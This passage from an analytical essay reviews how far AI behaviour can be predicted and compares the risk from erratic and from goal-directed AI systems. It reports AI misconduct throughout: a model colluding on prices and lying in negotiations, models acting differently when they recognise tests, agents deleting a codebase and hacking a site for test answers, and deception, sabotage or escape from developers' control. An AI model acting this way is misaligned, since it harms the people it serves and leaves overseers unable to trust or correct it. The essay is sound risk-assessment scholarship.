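Bostrom's remaining way of predicting an agent's behaviour relies on instrumental convergence. The objections from Gallow and others in the previous section limit how much can be predicted this way when the agent's goal is unknown. The method also requires a system to have goals that guide its actions, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment showed that a model's stated preferences may not guide what it does.

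The method is more informative when someone has given an agent a goal. In a simulation mentioned by Marks and colleagues, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. An economist could have listed price-fixing in advance as a way to raise profits, but might not have foreseen the particular lies. For current models, thinking about which actions would serve a goal can give testers a list of behaviours to look for, but not the probability of each.

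### Arguments that prediction is impossible

Some writers think that these difficulties are impossible to overcome. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no person could consistently predict the exact actions of a superintelligence, even if they knew its final goals:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
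3. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The second step fails if the predictor can use a machine. A beginner with an identical copy of a chess program, running on the same settings, can predict its moves by giving the copy the same position. Arbital's entry on *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". The example shows that someone can predict a decision without being clever enough to think of it. It is not much of a safety plan, because running a copy of a dangerous system may be no safer than running the original.

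Even if we accept the second step, the argument rules out very little, because its conclusion holds if a person mispredicts a single decision. Someone far less intelligent than the system could still predict most of its decisions, or their results. Yampolskiy accepts this, saying that predictions better than chance remain possible and that developers can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He even predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

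Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. For example, no method can determine in every case whether a program will ever print the word "hello". But we can easily tell that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will do so. A forecaster needs a method that works often enough for the systems people actually build, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

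Many physical systems are unpredictable in detail but predictable overall. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that the exact course of a simple chaotic system may be impossible to predict even when the statistics of its motion are reliably predictable. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes that seem to require simulating every step can be predicted at a coarser level of description. These examples don't prove that the average behaviour of AI systems will be predictable, but they show that an impossibility result about details doesn't rule it out.

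In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no research can reliably establish that a model is safe. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Every test before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has passed, but the same argument works with any later date, so infinitely many harmful rules will always fit the evidence.

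Tests cannot logically exclude every such rule, but that does not make the rules likely. For example, we might give the simple rule a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the infinitely many alternatives, with 0.05 for the first, 0.025 for the second, and so on. The 0.9 is an assumption that evidence about training would have to justify.

The same reasoning would make people unpredictable, since a lifelong honest person could be following a rule to start lying next Tuesday. Yet Arvan proposes controlling AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. Those methods require at least rough predictions of how people or machines will respond to incentives.

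A narrower version of Arvan's argument is much harder to answer. No language model has had real power over humanity, so nobody has been able to test how one would behave if it did. Arvan also points out that models can recognise tests and give the answers they expect the experimenters to want. A rule such as "behave well while people are watching" deserves more attention than a rule with an arbitrary date, because a model could plausibly learn it in training. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than 1 per cent of the time in similar situations, but that calculation does not apply to a situation in which the model knows that nobody can stop it.

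### The "Predictable AI" programme

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that forecasters should try to predict whether a system's behaviour will be acceptable, rather than the behaviour itself. It calls the quantities worth predicting "validity indicators", such as whether an answer will be correct or a journey safe. People often use AI to get results they could not have produced themselves, so predicting every step would be impractical and sometimes undesirable.

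One of the paper's examples is a set of self-driving cars that perform equally well on average. One car does worse as roads become more winding, while another's failures follow no obvious pattern. The first is more useful, because its owner can keep it off winding roads.

The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the average error of the best available predictor:

unpredictability = the lowest average error that any predictor within a given budget can achieve

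The budget limits resources such as data and computing power, so a system may become more predictable when someone builds a better predictor. Chance sets a lower limit on unpredictability. If a system succeeds 70 per cent of the time and nothing distinguishes its successes from its failures, the best forecast is always a 0.7 probability of success. The average squared error is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and more computing power can't reduce it. A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, like the player who always shows heads, so the researchers want systems to be both predictable and good.

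Imperfect predictions can still be useful. In an experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a small model to predict when versions of GPT-3 would fail at reformatting data. By skipping tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried this on a larger scale with 15 language models. They used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each required, and on how hard the answer was to guess. They then trained a simple predictor for each of the 15 models to estimate that model's chance of answering a question correctly.

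AUROC measures how well the predictors distinguished successes from failures. It is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The second measure, calibration error, is the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and how often the model succeeded.

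| What was new to the predictor | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Even on a new benchmark, the predictors did much better than chance, and their stated probabilities were typically within about 4 percentage points of the actual success rates. This is direct evidence against the view that language models are too complex for useful prediction. Prediction did get worse on less familiar questions, mainly for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of varied and very difficult questions, which more data could fix.

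A more capable model can be easier to predict when the question is whether it will succeed. On new questions from familiar tasks, predictions of success had the highest AUROC for GPT-4o, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the much weaker Davinci-002. The AUROC was 0.85 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models.

These models are now old, and the questions had answers that researchers could check. Predicting harmful behaviour is harder, because serious cases are rare and a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

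## How should a risk analysis weigh goal-directed agents against erratic ones?

An analyst who can't tell whether future systems will be goal-directed or erratic can still estimate the risk by treating it as a mixture. For each type of system, the analyst estimates how likely that type is, how likely it is to cause serious harm, and how large the harm would be. Multiplying the three and adding up the results gives the expected harm:

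expected harm = Σ P(type) × P(harm, given the type) × size of the harm

Suppose a government is assessing an AI system that will run much of a country's freight. Officials think the system will probably be erratic, but that it might competently pursue a goal nobody intended. They settle on these invented figures:

| | Erratic | Goal-directed, with the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the type | 0.9 | 0.1 |
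| Chance of serious harm | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Size of the harm | $2 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected harm | $0.9 billion | $2 billion |

The system is nine times as likely to be erratic as goal-directed, but more than two thirds of the expected harm comes from the possibility that it is goal-directed. Real systems won't divide so neatly into two types, so the analyst can add a column for any other type that seems likely or dangerous enough to matter.

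### Where extra effort prevents the most harm

To decide where to spend its next $10 million, the government needs to know how much the money would reduce the expected harm from each kind of failure, as well as how large that harm is. Suppose each $10 million spent on erratic failures removes 40 per cent of the remaining harm from them, because engineers already know how to add checks and backups. Suppose also that the same sum spent on making sure the system has the right goal removes only 5 per cent of the harm from goal-directed systems, because nobody is sure how to do it.

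The first $10 million spent on erratic failures then prevents $360 million of expected harm, and the next three increments of $10 million prevent $216 million, $130 million and $78 million. The first $10 million spent on goals prevents only $100 million. The government should therefore spend $30 million on erratic failures before it spends anything on goals, even though goal-directed systems account for most of the expected harm. If a research breakthrough raised the 5 per cent to 20, the first $10 million spent on goals would prevent $400 million and should be spent first. The probability of each type matters only as one factor in these products.

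In the comments on Krueger's post about convergent rationality, one commenter argued that even a 1 per cent chance that the thesis is true gives it most of its implications for strategy, and that setting the concern aside should take much stronger evidence than raising it. Krueger largely agreed, but thought that researchers should try to reduce existential risk as fast as possible instead of looking only for solutions that inspire high confidence, and that it can be worth making an unsafe-looking method somewhat safer. The freight example supports Krueger's view, because a type of system with a 1 per cent probability could deserve a great deal of work or very little, depending on what the work would achieve.

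### A thousand copies of one system

Expected harm also leaves out whether failures happen together. Take a city where 1,000 delivery robots carry medicine, all running the same software. Each robot has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, and 50 human drivers are on standby to replace any that fail. The failures might be independent, or they might share a single cause, so that each day either every robot fails or none does.

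| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | Between 4 and 16 robots fail | No robots fail |
| Chance of running out of standby drivers | Practically zero | 1 per cent a day |
| Worst day in ten years | Just over 20 robots fail | All 1,000 robots fail |

If every failure did the same damage, the city's long-run losses would be the same whether failures were independent or shared a cause. But the damage from a failure usually depends on how many others happen at the same time. There are enough drivers to replace the robots that break down independently, but a shared cause leaves 950 robots without replacements on three or four days a year.

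Even a small shared risk can dominate the worst case. Suppose that each day, each robot has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the whole fleet fails together. The average is still about ten failures a day, but about once every three years no medicine arrives by robot. Testing a single robot could not show this shared risk, because the robot would fail 1 per cent of the time in every version of the example. To detect it, the city would have to record whether robots fail on the same days.

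Copies of an AI agent often share systematic failures, because agents with the same training tend to respond in the same way to the same situation. If every robot in a city's fleet misreads flood warnings, and the city issues one on 1 per cent of days, the whole fleet will fail together on those days. But a failure that doesn't come from pursuing a goal can also spread widely. Brian Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) gives the example of the CrowdStrike incident, in which one cybersecurity firm's error spread through its customers and caused widespread disruption.

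Buying robots from several developers would help only if their software failed at different times. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, so models from different companies may offer less protection than they would if their errors were independent.

A wrong goal is particularly dangerous when copies of a model share it, because they could work together towards it. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the study's researchers argued that a model whose errors are nearly all variance is much safer in this respect. If such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so the copies would often get in each other's way. The researcher made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a harmful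 goal.

### Safeguards for each kind of failure

Redundancy and repeated checks work well against erratic failure. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If two copies watch the same instruments and each is independently distracted 1 per cent of the time, both are distracted only 0.01 per cent of the time. With a third independent copy, all three are distracted only 0.0001 per cent of the time.

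Extra copies of an AI give little protection against systematic failure. Suppose the developers rewarded the plant's AI for producing electricity, and it learned to ignore alarms that would interrupt production. A second copy would probably ignore them too. The developers would have to change the reward or the training data, then test the new version in the situations where the old one failed and in similar ones. But a change to training affects every copy, so a mistaken correction can cause them all to fail.

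Repeated checks also have to come before an irreversible action. For example, an agent can write and compare five plans for opening a valve before touching it. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, to reduce variance much as averaging does.

A goal-directed agent is also harder to guard against because it may adapt to the safeguards. Jackson recommends limiting how fast agents can act, for example by capping the number of orders they may place per hour, in case one mistakenly orders thousands of a part when it needed one. With a cap of ten orders an hour, an agent that mistakenly tried to place 5,000 would be blocked after the first ten, and someone would have time to intervene. But an agent that wanted 5,000 parts for its own purposes could place ten orders an hour for three weeks without exceeding the cap.

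| Safeguard | Erratic failure | Systematic failure without a plan | Goal-directed agent that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several copies vote | Works well if their errors are independent | Copies tend to make the same error | Copies may share the goal |
| A different system or a person checks the work | Works well | Works if the checker does not have the same fault | The agent may learn what the checker misses |
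| Limits on speed and access | Contain the damage | Contain the damage | Slow the agent down, but it may find a way round them |
| Changes to training and goals | Help if they make the system more reliable | Main remedy | Main remedy, but hard to confirm if the agent behaves well in tests |
| A manual backup | Works | Works | Works unless the agent can disable it |

### The case for putting goal-directed agents first

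Some researchers give priority to capable goal-directed agents because the danger from them could grow quickly. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect this. First, more capable models are more likely to be "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them. This is partly because they may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. Second, companies will give them more access and less supervision because that will be productive. Third, they will be better at doing harm, such as sabotaging safety research, escaping their developers' control or, in the extreme case, taking power from people.

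These effects multiply. If a new model is twice as likely to be egregiously misaligned, has twice the chance of an opportunity to do harm, and is twice as likely to succeed, the risk rises eightfold. The article's author gives rough estimates for three levels of capability, on the assumption that the developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment:

| What the AI can do | The risk is as bad as this chance of AI takeover |
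|---|---|
| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25 per cent |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | 5 per cent |
| Just barely automate AI research completely | 25 per cent |

These numbers are one person's guesses, and the author calls them very uncertain. But they illustrate why the probability of a type is a poor guide to how much attention it needs. The author expects that the chance of egregious misalignment will probably exceed 5 per cent well before the overall risk is comparable to a 3 per cent chance of takeover, because early misaligned models would have too little ability and access to do the worst damage. The author therefore puts less weight on tests of when developers should start worrying about misalignment, and thinks that efforts to demonstrate the danger should concentrate on models that are already very capable and in heavy use.

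This argument requires that a model can deceive people and work against them for long enough to matter, and researchers who expect capable systems to be erratic doubt that this will be common. The model need not be perfectly rational, since a fairly reliable agent can complete a long plan, as the earlier 20-step example showed.

### Industrial accidents and effective capability

Sohl-Dickstein expects AI systems to fail mostly by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal, causing harms more like industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover. On this view, people should worry less about existential risk from errors in an AI's values, though Sohl-Dickstein still considers alignment research important.

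Sohl-Dickstein argues that one advantage of erratic systems is that their faults will be obvious at every stage of development. A highly coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with people's interests. This argument has some merit. A deceptive agent with a 1 per cent chance each day of giving itself away would have less than a 3 per cent chance of going undetected for a year. But if the daily chance were 0.1 per cent, the chance of going undetected would be 69 per cent. People would also have to recognise the slip as a sign of deception, which could be difficult if the agent often made harmless mistakes.

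Even an erratic system could achieve a great deal, however, by Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula for effectiveness:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

Suppose a human team has a total capability of 100 and applies 60 per cent of it coherently, while an AI has a total capability of 300 and applies 30 per cent of it coherently. The team's effective capability is 60 and the AI's is 90, although the AI is half as coherent. The AI would stay ahead until its coherent share fell to 20 per cent. If its total capability rose to 1,000, it would stay ahead with any coherent share above 6 per cent.

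Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring effective capability by experiment. A commenter on the critique of Hägele and colleagues' paper argues that a capable agent might stay incoherent because its effort is limited and it may gain more by pursuing what it wants than by making itself more consistent. Such an agent could then permanently disempower a more coherent but less intelligent one. The commenter also suggests that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence, but presents this as a hypothesis and gives no evidence.

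Sohl-Dickstein's main claim in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* is about which kind of failure is more likely, and he allows that effectiveness may rise as coherence falls. A commenter objects that the argument must assume that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and calls the argument "obviously wrong" when put that way. This is a fair objection to any claim that incoherence alone makes a powerful system safe, but it is less fair to Sohl-Dickstein.

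The formula is a better guide to what an agent can achieve than to the harm it can do. In the example, the AI applies 210 of its 300 units incoherently. Those units might go to waste, undo the AI's other work, or cause accidents, and the formula gives the same result in all three cases. An analyst therefore needs separate estimates of what a system could achieve if it had the wrong goal and of what it could break by accident.

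Sohl-Dickstein also suggests checking whether intelligence and coherence begin to increase together and, if so, thinks we should worry more about systems that pursue the wrong goal. This could happen if sufficiently intelligent systems use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, as people may do when they form organisations with a mission.

### Systems that fit neither type

Krueger argues that AIs "need not be hyperrational" to pose an existential risk. One of Krueger's two examples is an AI like a superintelligent human. It has many cognitive biases and doubts whether less intelligent beings matter morally, but it pursues goals skillfully enough to thoroughly outcompete people. Such a system could be overconfident or inconsistent about small gambles and still be very dangerous. It belongs with the goal-directed agents in a risk analysis, because its biases would protect people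 only if they made its harmful plans fail.

Krueger's other example, which is more like a plague, is an AI so well adapted to conditions on Earth that it spreads and wipes people out, although it has no model of the world and makes no plans. It would not need to be reliable either. Suppose each copy of a program tries twice to copy itself before someone deletes it, and 45 per cent of the attempts fail. Each copy leaves 1.1 successors on average, so 1,000 copies become more than 17,000 after 30 generations. If 55 per cent of attempts failed, each copy would leave 0.9 successors on average and the population would shrink. To contain such a program, defenders need to bring the average number of successors per copy below one, but they don't need to know what goals the program has, if any.

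Groups are harder to classify because a group can be more consistent than its members. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that companies' internal rules may let many people pursue a goal more coherently than individuals could alone. Erratic AI agents might also act more coherently as a group by checking each other's work. An agent that chooses the wrong action at 10 per cent of steps would probably fail at a 20-step plan that one wrong action can ruin, but other agents might catch its mistakes first.

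| Who chooses each action | Chance of a wrong action at each step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 per cent | 12 per cent |
| A majority of three agents | 2.8 per cent | 57 per cent |
| A majority of five agents | 0.9 per cent | 84 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Voting is a safeguard if the agents share a good goal, but it also makes them much more likely to achieve a harmful one. Adding redundancy before checking what a system has learned to pursue can therefore reduce the risk from erratic behavior while increasing the risk that the system achieves a harmful goal.

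Groups of agents can also turn small errors into large ones. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that what he called "normal accidents" are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Connecting fast, unpredictable AI agents to power grids or supply chains could create the same conditions. For example, one agent might order far too many parts, another might redirect lorries to deliver them, and a third might raise prices because lorries had become scarce. Each agent after the first would be responding reasonably to what it saw, and none would be pursuing a harmful goal.

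Someone could also use an erratic system to build a goal-directed one. A commenter on Krueger's post points out that even if advanced AI systems did not become more rational by themselves, a person might be able to use them to create one that would. The system need not be reliable if people can test its results. If an AI has a 1 per cent chance of finding a useful improvement to an agent's training on each attempt, and a test can identify the improvement, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The probability that the mixture assigns to goal-directed systems next year therefore depends partly on how people use erratic systems before then.

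### How recent assessments treat the two risks

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and academics. It describes risk assessment as estimating the severity and likelihood of potential harms, which fits the mixture approach. It covers both accidents and the pursuit of unintended goals. In one accident in July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

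The scenarios for losing control of AI also range from accidental to intentional, according to Casper and Mindermann, and may involve one system or many. In some, AI systems undermine people's control to pursue their own goals. In others, people deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI gradually gains economic, cultural and political influence without any single system seizing it. The contributors judge that current systems are not capable enough to cause a full loss of control, but that some have used limited versions of the abilities this would require in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced.

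Casper and Mindermann don't require analysts to decide whether a system really has goals. They say scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so most alignment research focuses on behaviour. Assessors can measure what a system can do and how often it tends to do it, which correspond roughly to the size and probability of harm in the mixture. These measurements are biased, however, because the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst a system could do, and some systems behave differently when they recognise a test. Both problems are more serious for goal-directed systems, whose worst behaviour may be rare or deliberately hidden.

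Some proposed safeguards do not depend on the type of failure. Casper and Mindermann argue that the systems hardest to control combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so developers can reduce the danger by limiting any one of them. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and highly intelligent in its own domain, but it would pose little risk of a loss of control because it could only drive. It could still crash, so such limits do more to prevent takeover than accidents. The 2026 edition also makes society's resilience a separate priority for the first time, because a growing number of incidents has shown that preventing harm is not enough.

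In the RAND paper, Jackson concentrates on accidents, setting aside both extreme abundance and human extinction to study futures in which damaging AI incidents are common but not catastrophic. Jackson argues that the costs of these incidents could add up and cancel out the benefits of AI. For instance, if AI brought a country benefits of $100 billion a year and accidents cost it $102 billion, cutting accident costs by 5 per cent would turn a net loss into a net gain of about $3 billion.

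The measures Jackson recommends include limits on agents' speed and permissions, "firebreaks" that stop an incident spreading between firms, and ways of running essential services without AI. Most of them work even if nobody has established what caused an incident, which helps considerably when investigators can't tell whether an agent blundered, pursued a goal of its own, or followed the instructions of a criminal or a foreign government. For the same reason, they suit an analyst who is unsure how to divide probability between erratic and goal-directed systems.

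Jackson stresses that studying the middle of the range does not justify ignoring the extremes, and suggests that measures adopted for ordinary accidents could also help in a catastrophe. This is most plausible for manual backups and secure infrastructure, which would make a country harder to disable whatever the attacker's motives. A limit on how fast agents may place orders would help much less against a system that had worked out how to get it removed.

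## How confident can anyone be about AI systems that do not yet exist?

When an analyst assigns probabilities to erratic and goal-directed systems, the numbers rest on arguments about machines that nobody has built. How much confidence an argument deserves depends partly on how strong its conclusion is. Here are four claims about AI systems resisting shutdown, where "by default" means unless developers take special steps to prevent it:

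| Claim | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some possible AI would resist | One design that would | A proof that no design could |
| Most AIs would resist | An argument that covers most of the designs people might build | Evidence that many of those designs would not |
| This design will resist by default | Tests of the design, or a good understanding of its training | Copies that accept shutdown without special measures |
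| Every sufficiently intelligent AI would resist | A proof that covers every design | A single exception |

### Claims about all possible minds

Claims about every possible AI are the easiest to refute. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could describe. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there could be about two to the power of a trillion such minds. Each one is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some property to be true.

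The number of possible minds doesn't by itself make a claim about all of them false, since a theorem holds however many minds there are and no mind can have a contradictory property. But the warning against generalizing about all possible minds applies to reassuring claims as much as to alarming ones, including the claim that any truly intelligent machine would see that killing people is wrong and so would never do it.

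Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* allows claims about most minds. It also suggests that even if most designs have a property people dislike, designers may be able to find an unusual one without it. Thornley attempts this by proposing to build agents with gaps in their preferences, so that they accept being shut down.

A claim about most possible minds may also be a poor guide to the ones people will build. Today's leading language models are all neural networks trained on similar collections of human writing, so generalising about them is much safer than generalising about AI as a whole. Yudkowsky thought that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. That may be true across the whole range of possible designs, and developers could later build something quite different from today's models.

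### Omohundro's paper as a prediction

Omohundro argued that almost any powerful AI would protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed this argument and four other well-known writings about AI's future in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They divided Omohundro's argument into a weak claim, that an AI of an ordinary design could develop these drives even if nobody programmed them in, and a strong claim, that it very probably would.

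They consider the weak claim almost certainly true. Omohundro's chess computer improves itself, adopts a utility function and seeks more resources. Every step makes it better at chess, so all of this is consistent with its original programming. Recent events also support this claim. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test, so at least some systems will gain unauthorized access to complete a narrow task.

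Armstrong and colleagues used humans as a test case for the strong claim. If an AI could have any motive that a human can have, as some philosophers argue, then a claim about nearly all intelligent agents should also fit people, but this one fits them badly. Financial traders are perhaps the closest humans come to being expected utility maximisers, and only at work. Few people try hard to become more rational, some damage their minds for pleasure, and many reject powerful careers. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro had cited people's desire to improve themselves as evidence for the drives, so people without that desire should count as evidence against the drives.

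A commenter on *AI prediction case study 5*, the version of the review that Armstrong posted online, objected that people who give up some rationality for pleasure are not counterexamples. Rationality is a means to an end, and spending one's savings on a trip to Tahiti does not show that one never wanted money. This is a good defence of the claim that rationality is useful to people. But the strong claim is about what AIs will do, and the human cases still illustrate how easily other aims can lead someone to give up a useful means.

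According to Armstrong and colleagues, the strong claim needs several assumptions that Omohundro did not state:

1. Superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
2. The benefits of being harder to exploit outweigh the costs of becoming an expected utility maximiser.
3. Realistic AIs with utility functions are similar enough for one general claim to cover almost all of them, perhaps because their goals are simpler than human morality.
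4. The drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice anything else to its goals.

The drawbacks in the second assumption could be large. An expected utility maximiser will give up any amount of something its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in something the function includes. An agent that has no utility function yet, and doesn't fully understand its own values, might reasonably fear that adopting one would make it permanently lose something it cares about. A group of agents might also agree to remain somewhat irrational to preserve cohesion. The assumption is most plausible where competitors quickly exploit every weakness.

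Without the fourth assumption, the drives need not be dangerous. An AI with a mild drive for resources might buy more computers when they are cheap but never hurt anyone to get them.

Even this list is incomplete. Armstrong and colleagues repeat the mistaken view that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that anyone who does not maximise expected utility can be exploited. They therefore overlook the assumption of complete preferences, which Thornley later pointed out. Three researchers who were looking for hidden assumptions missed this one, so there may be others that nobody has found.

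They still think Omohundro's model is useful as an idealisation, like economists' supply and demand curves, which describe simplified buyers and sellers. A designer can explain where a real system departs from the model and whether the departure makes it safer. For example, if a developer says that a system won't resist shutdown, the reason could be that it has no lasting goals, that it can't see that shutdown would frustrate its goals, or that it cares more about obeying, and each explanation can be tested differently.

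Armstrong and colleagues also counted it as evidence that whenever a critic proposed an easy way to remove the danger, defenders of the thesis found a flaw. In 2014, that was a fair reason to distrust quick rebuttals, though the people finding the flaws were defending their own position. The later objections from Thornley, Gallow and Thorstad are much harder to dismiss, and they mostly target the strong claim.

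### The chance that the argument is wrong

Argument uncertainty is the chance that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

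Suppose someone argues that the risk from a new AI system is one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1 per cent.

- The sound case contributes 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099.
- The flawed case contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the original estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

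A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all faced the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay also heats it.
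- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- The calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

An argument about advanced AI might use expected utility as its theory, an agent with a random utility function as its model, and a theorem about what such agents prefer as its calculation. A computer can check the theorem's proof, but not whether real AI systems resemble the model. Suppose we are 99.9 per cent sure of the proof, 80 per cent sure that the theory is adequate and, if it is, 50 per cent sure of the model. The whole argument then has about a 40 per cent chance of being sound (0.999 × 0.8 × 0.5).

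The same reasoning tempers confident predictions of doom. Suppose an argument concludes that advanced AI is 99 per cent certain to cause a catastrophe, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 per cent, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. Less extreme estimates move much less. With the 1 per cent figures from the first example, an estimate of 10 per cent falls only to about 9.9 per cent.

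The hardest number to estimate is usually the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The analyst has to estimate it from whatever else is known, because a mistake in the argument is not itself evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid people even to drop a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel out. People have proposed mechanisms by which advanced AI could cause a disaster, so the analyst has to judge how plausible those mechanisms are.

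Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. In one of their examples, the method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the original estimate should be kept, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

Further arguments for the same conclusion reduce the uncertainty if they can fail independently. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. They also argued that if the black holes survived and could swallow the Earth quickly, similar ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

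Two independent arguments that each have a 10 per cent chance of being flawed have a 1 per cent chance of both being flawed. If both depend on the same assumption, and it has an 8 per cent chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 8 per cent. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that it will have stable goals, so an analyst gains less confidence from several of them than from the same number of independent arguments.

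### Chains of premises

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. These are the 2021 figures for the first four:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable systems that plan and understand power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
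| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5 per cent implies that, if his earlier premises hold, the probability that the last two also hold is a little over one third. Those two premises are that humanity permanently loses control and that this is an existential catastrophe.

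Two careful people who differ only slightly about the probability of each premise can disagree widely about the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. Six premises at 60 per cent each give 5 per cent, while six at 70 per cent give 12 per cent, six at 80 give 26 and six at 90 give 53.

Carlsmith discusses three ways this method can mislead. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Serious failures are more likely in a world where safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, so Carlsmith raised the fourth probability. Someone who forgot to do this and set that probability at 30 per cent would get 6 per cent instead of 14 for the product of the first four probabilities.

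Second, people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent can give a five-step argument at most 59 per cent, and a twenty-step argument at most 12 per cent. The number of steps is partly a choice, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, divides Carlsmith's argument into a somewhat different set of claims. Using fewer premises does not fully solve the problem, because one broad premise can hide several conditions.

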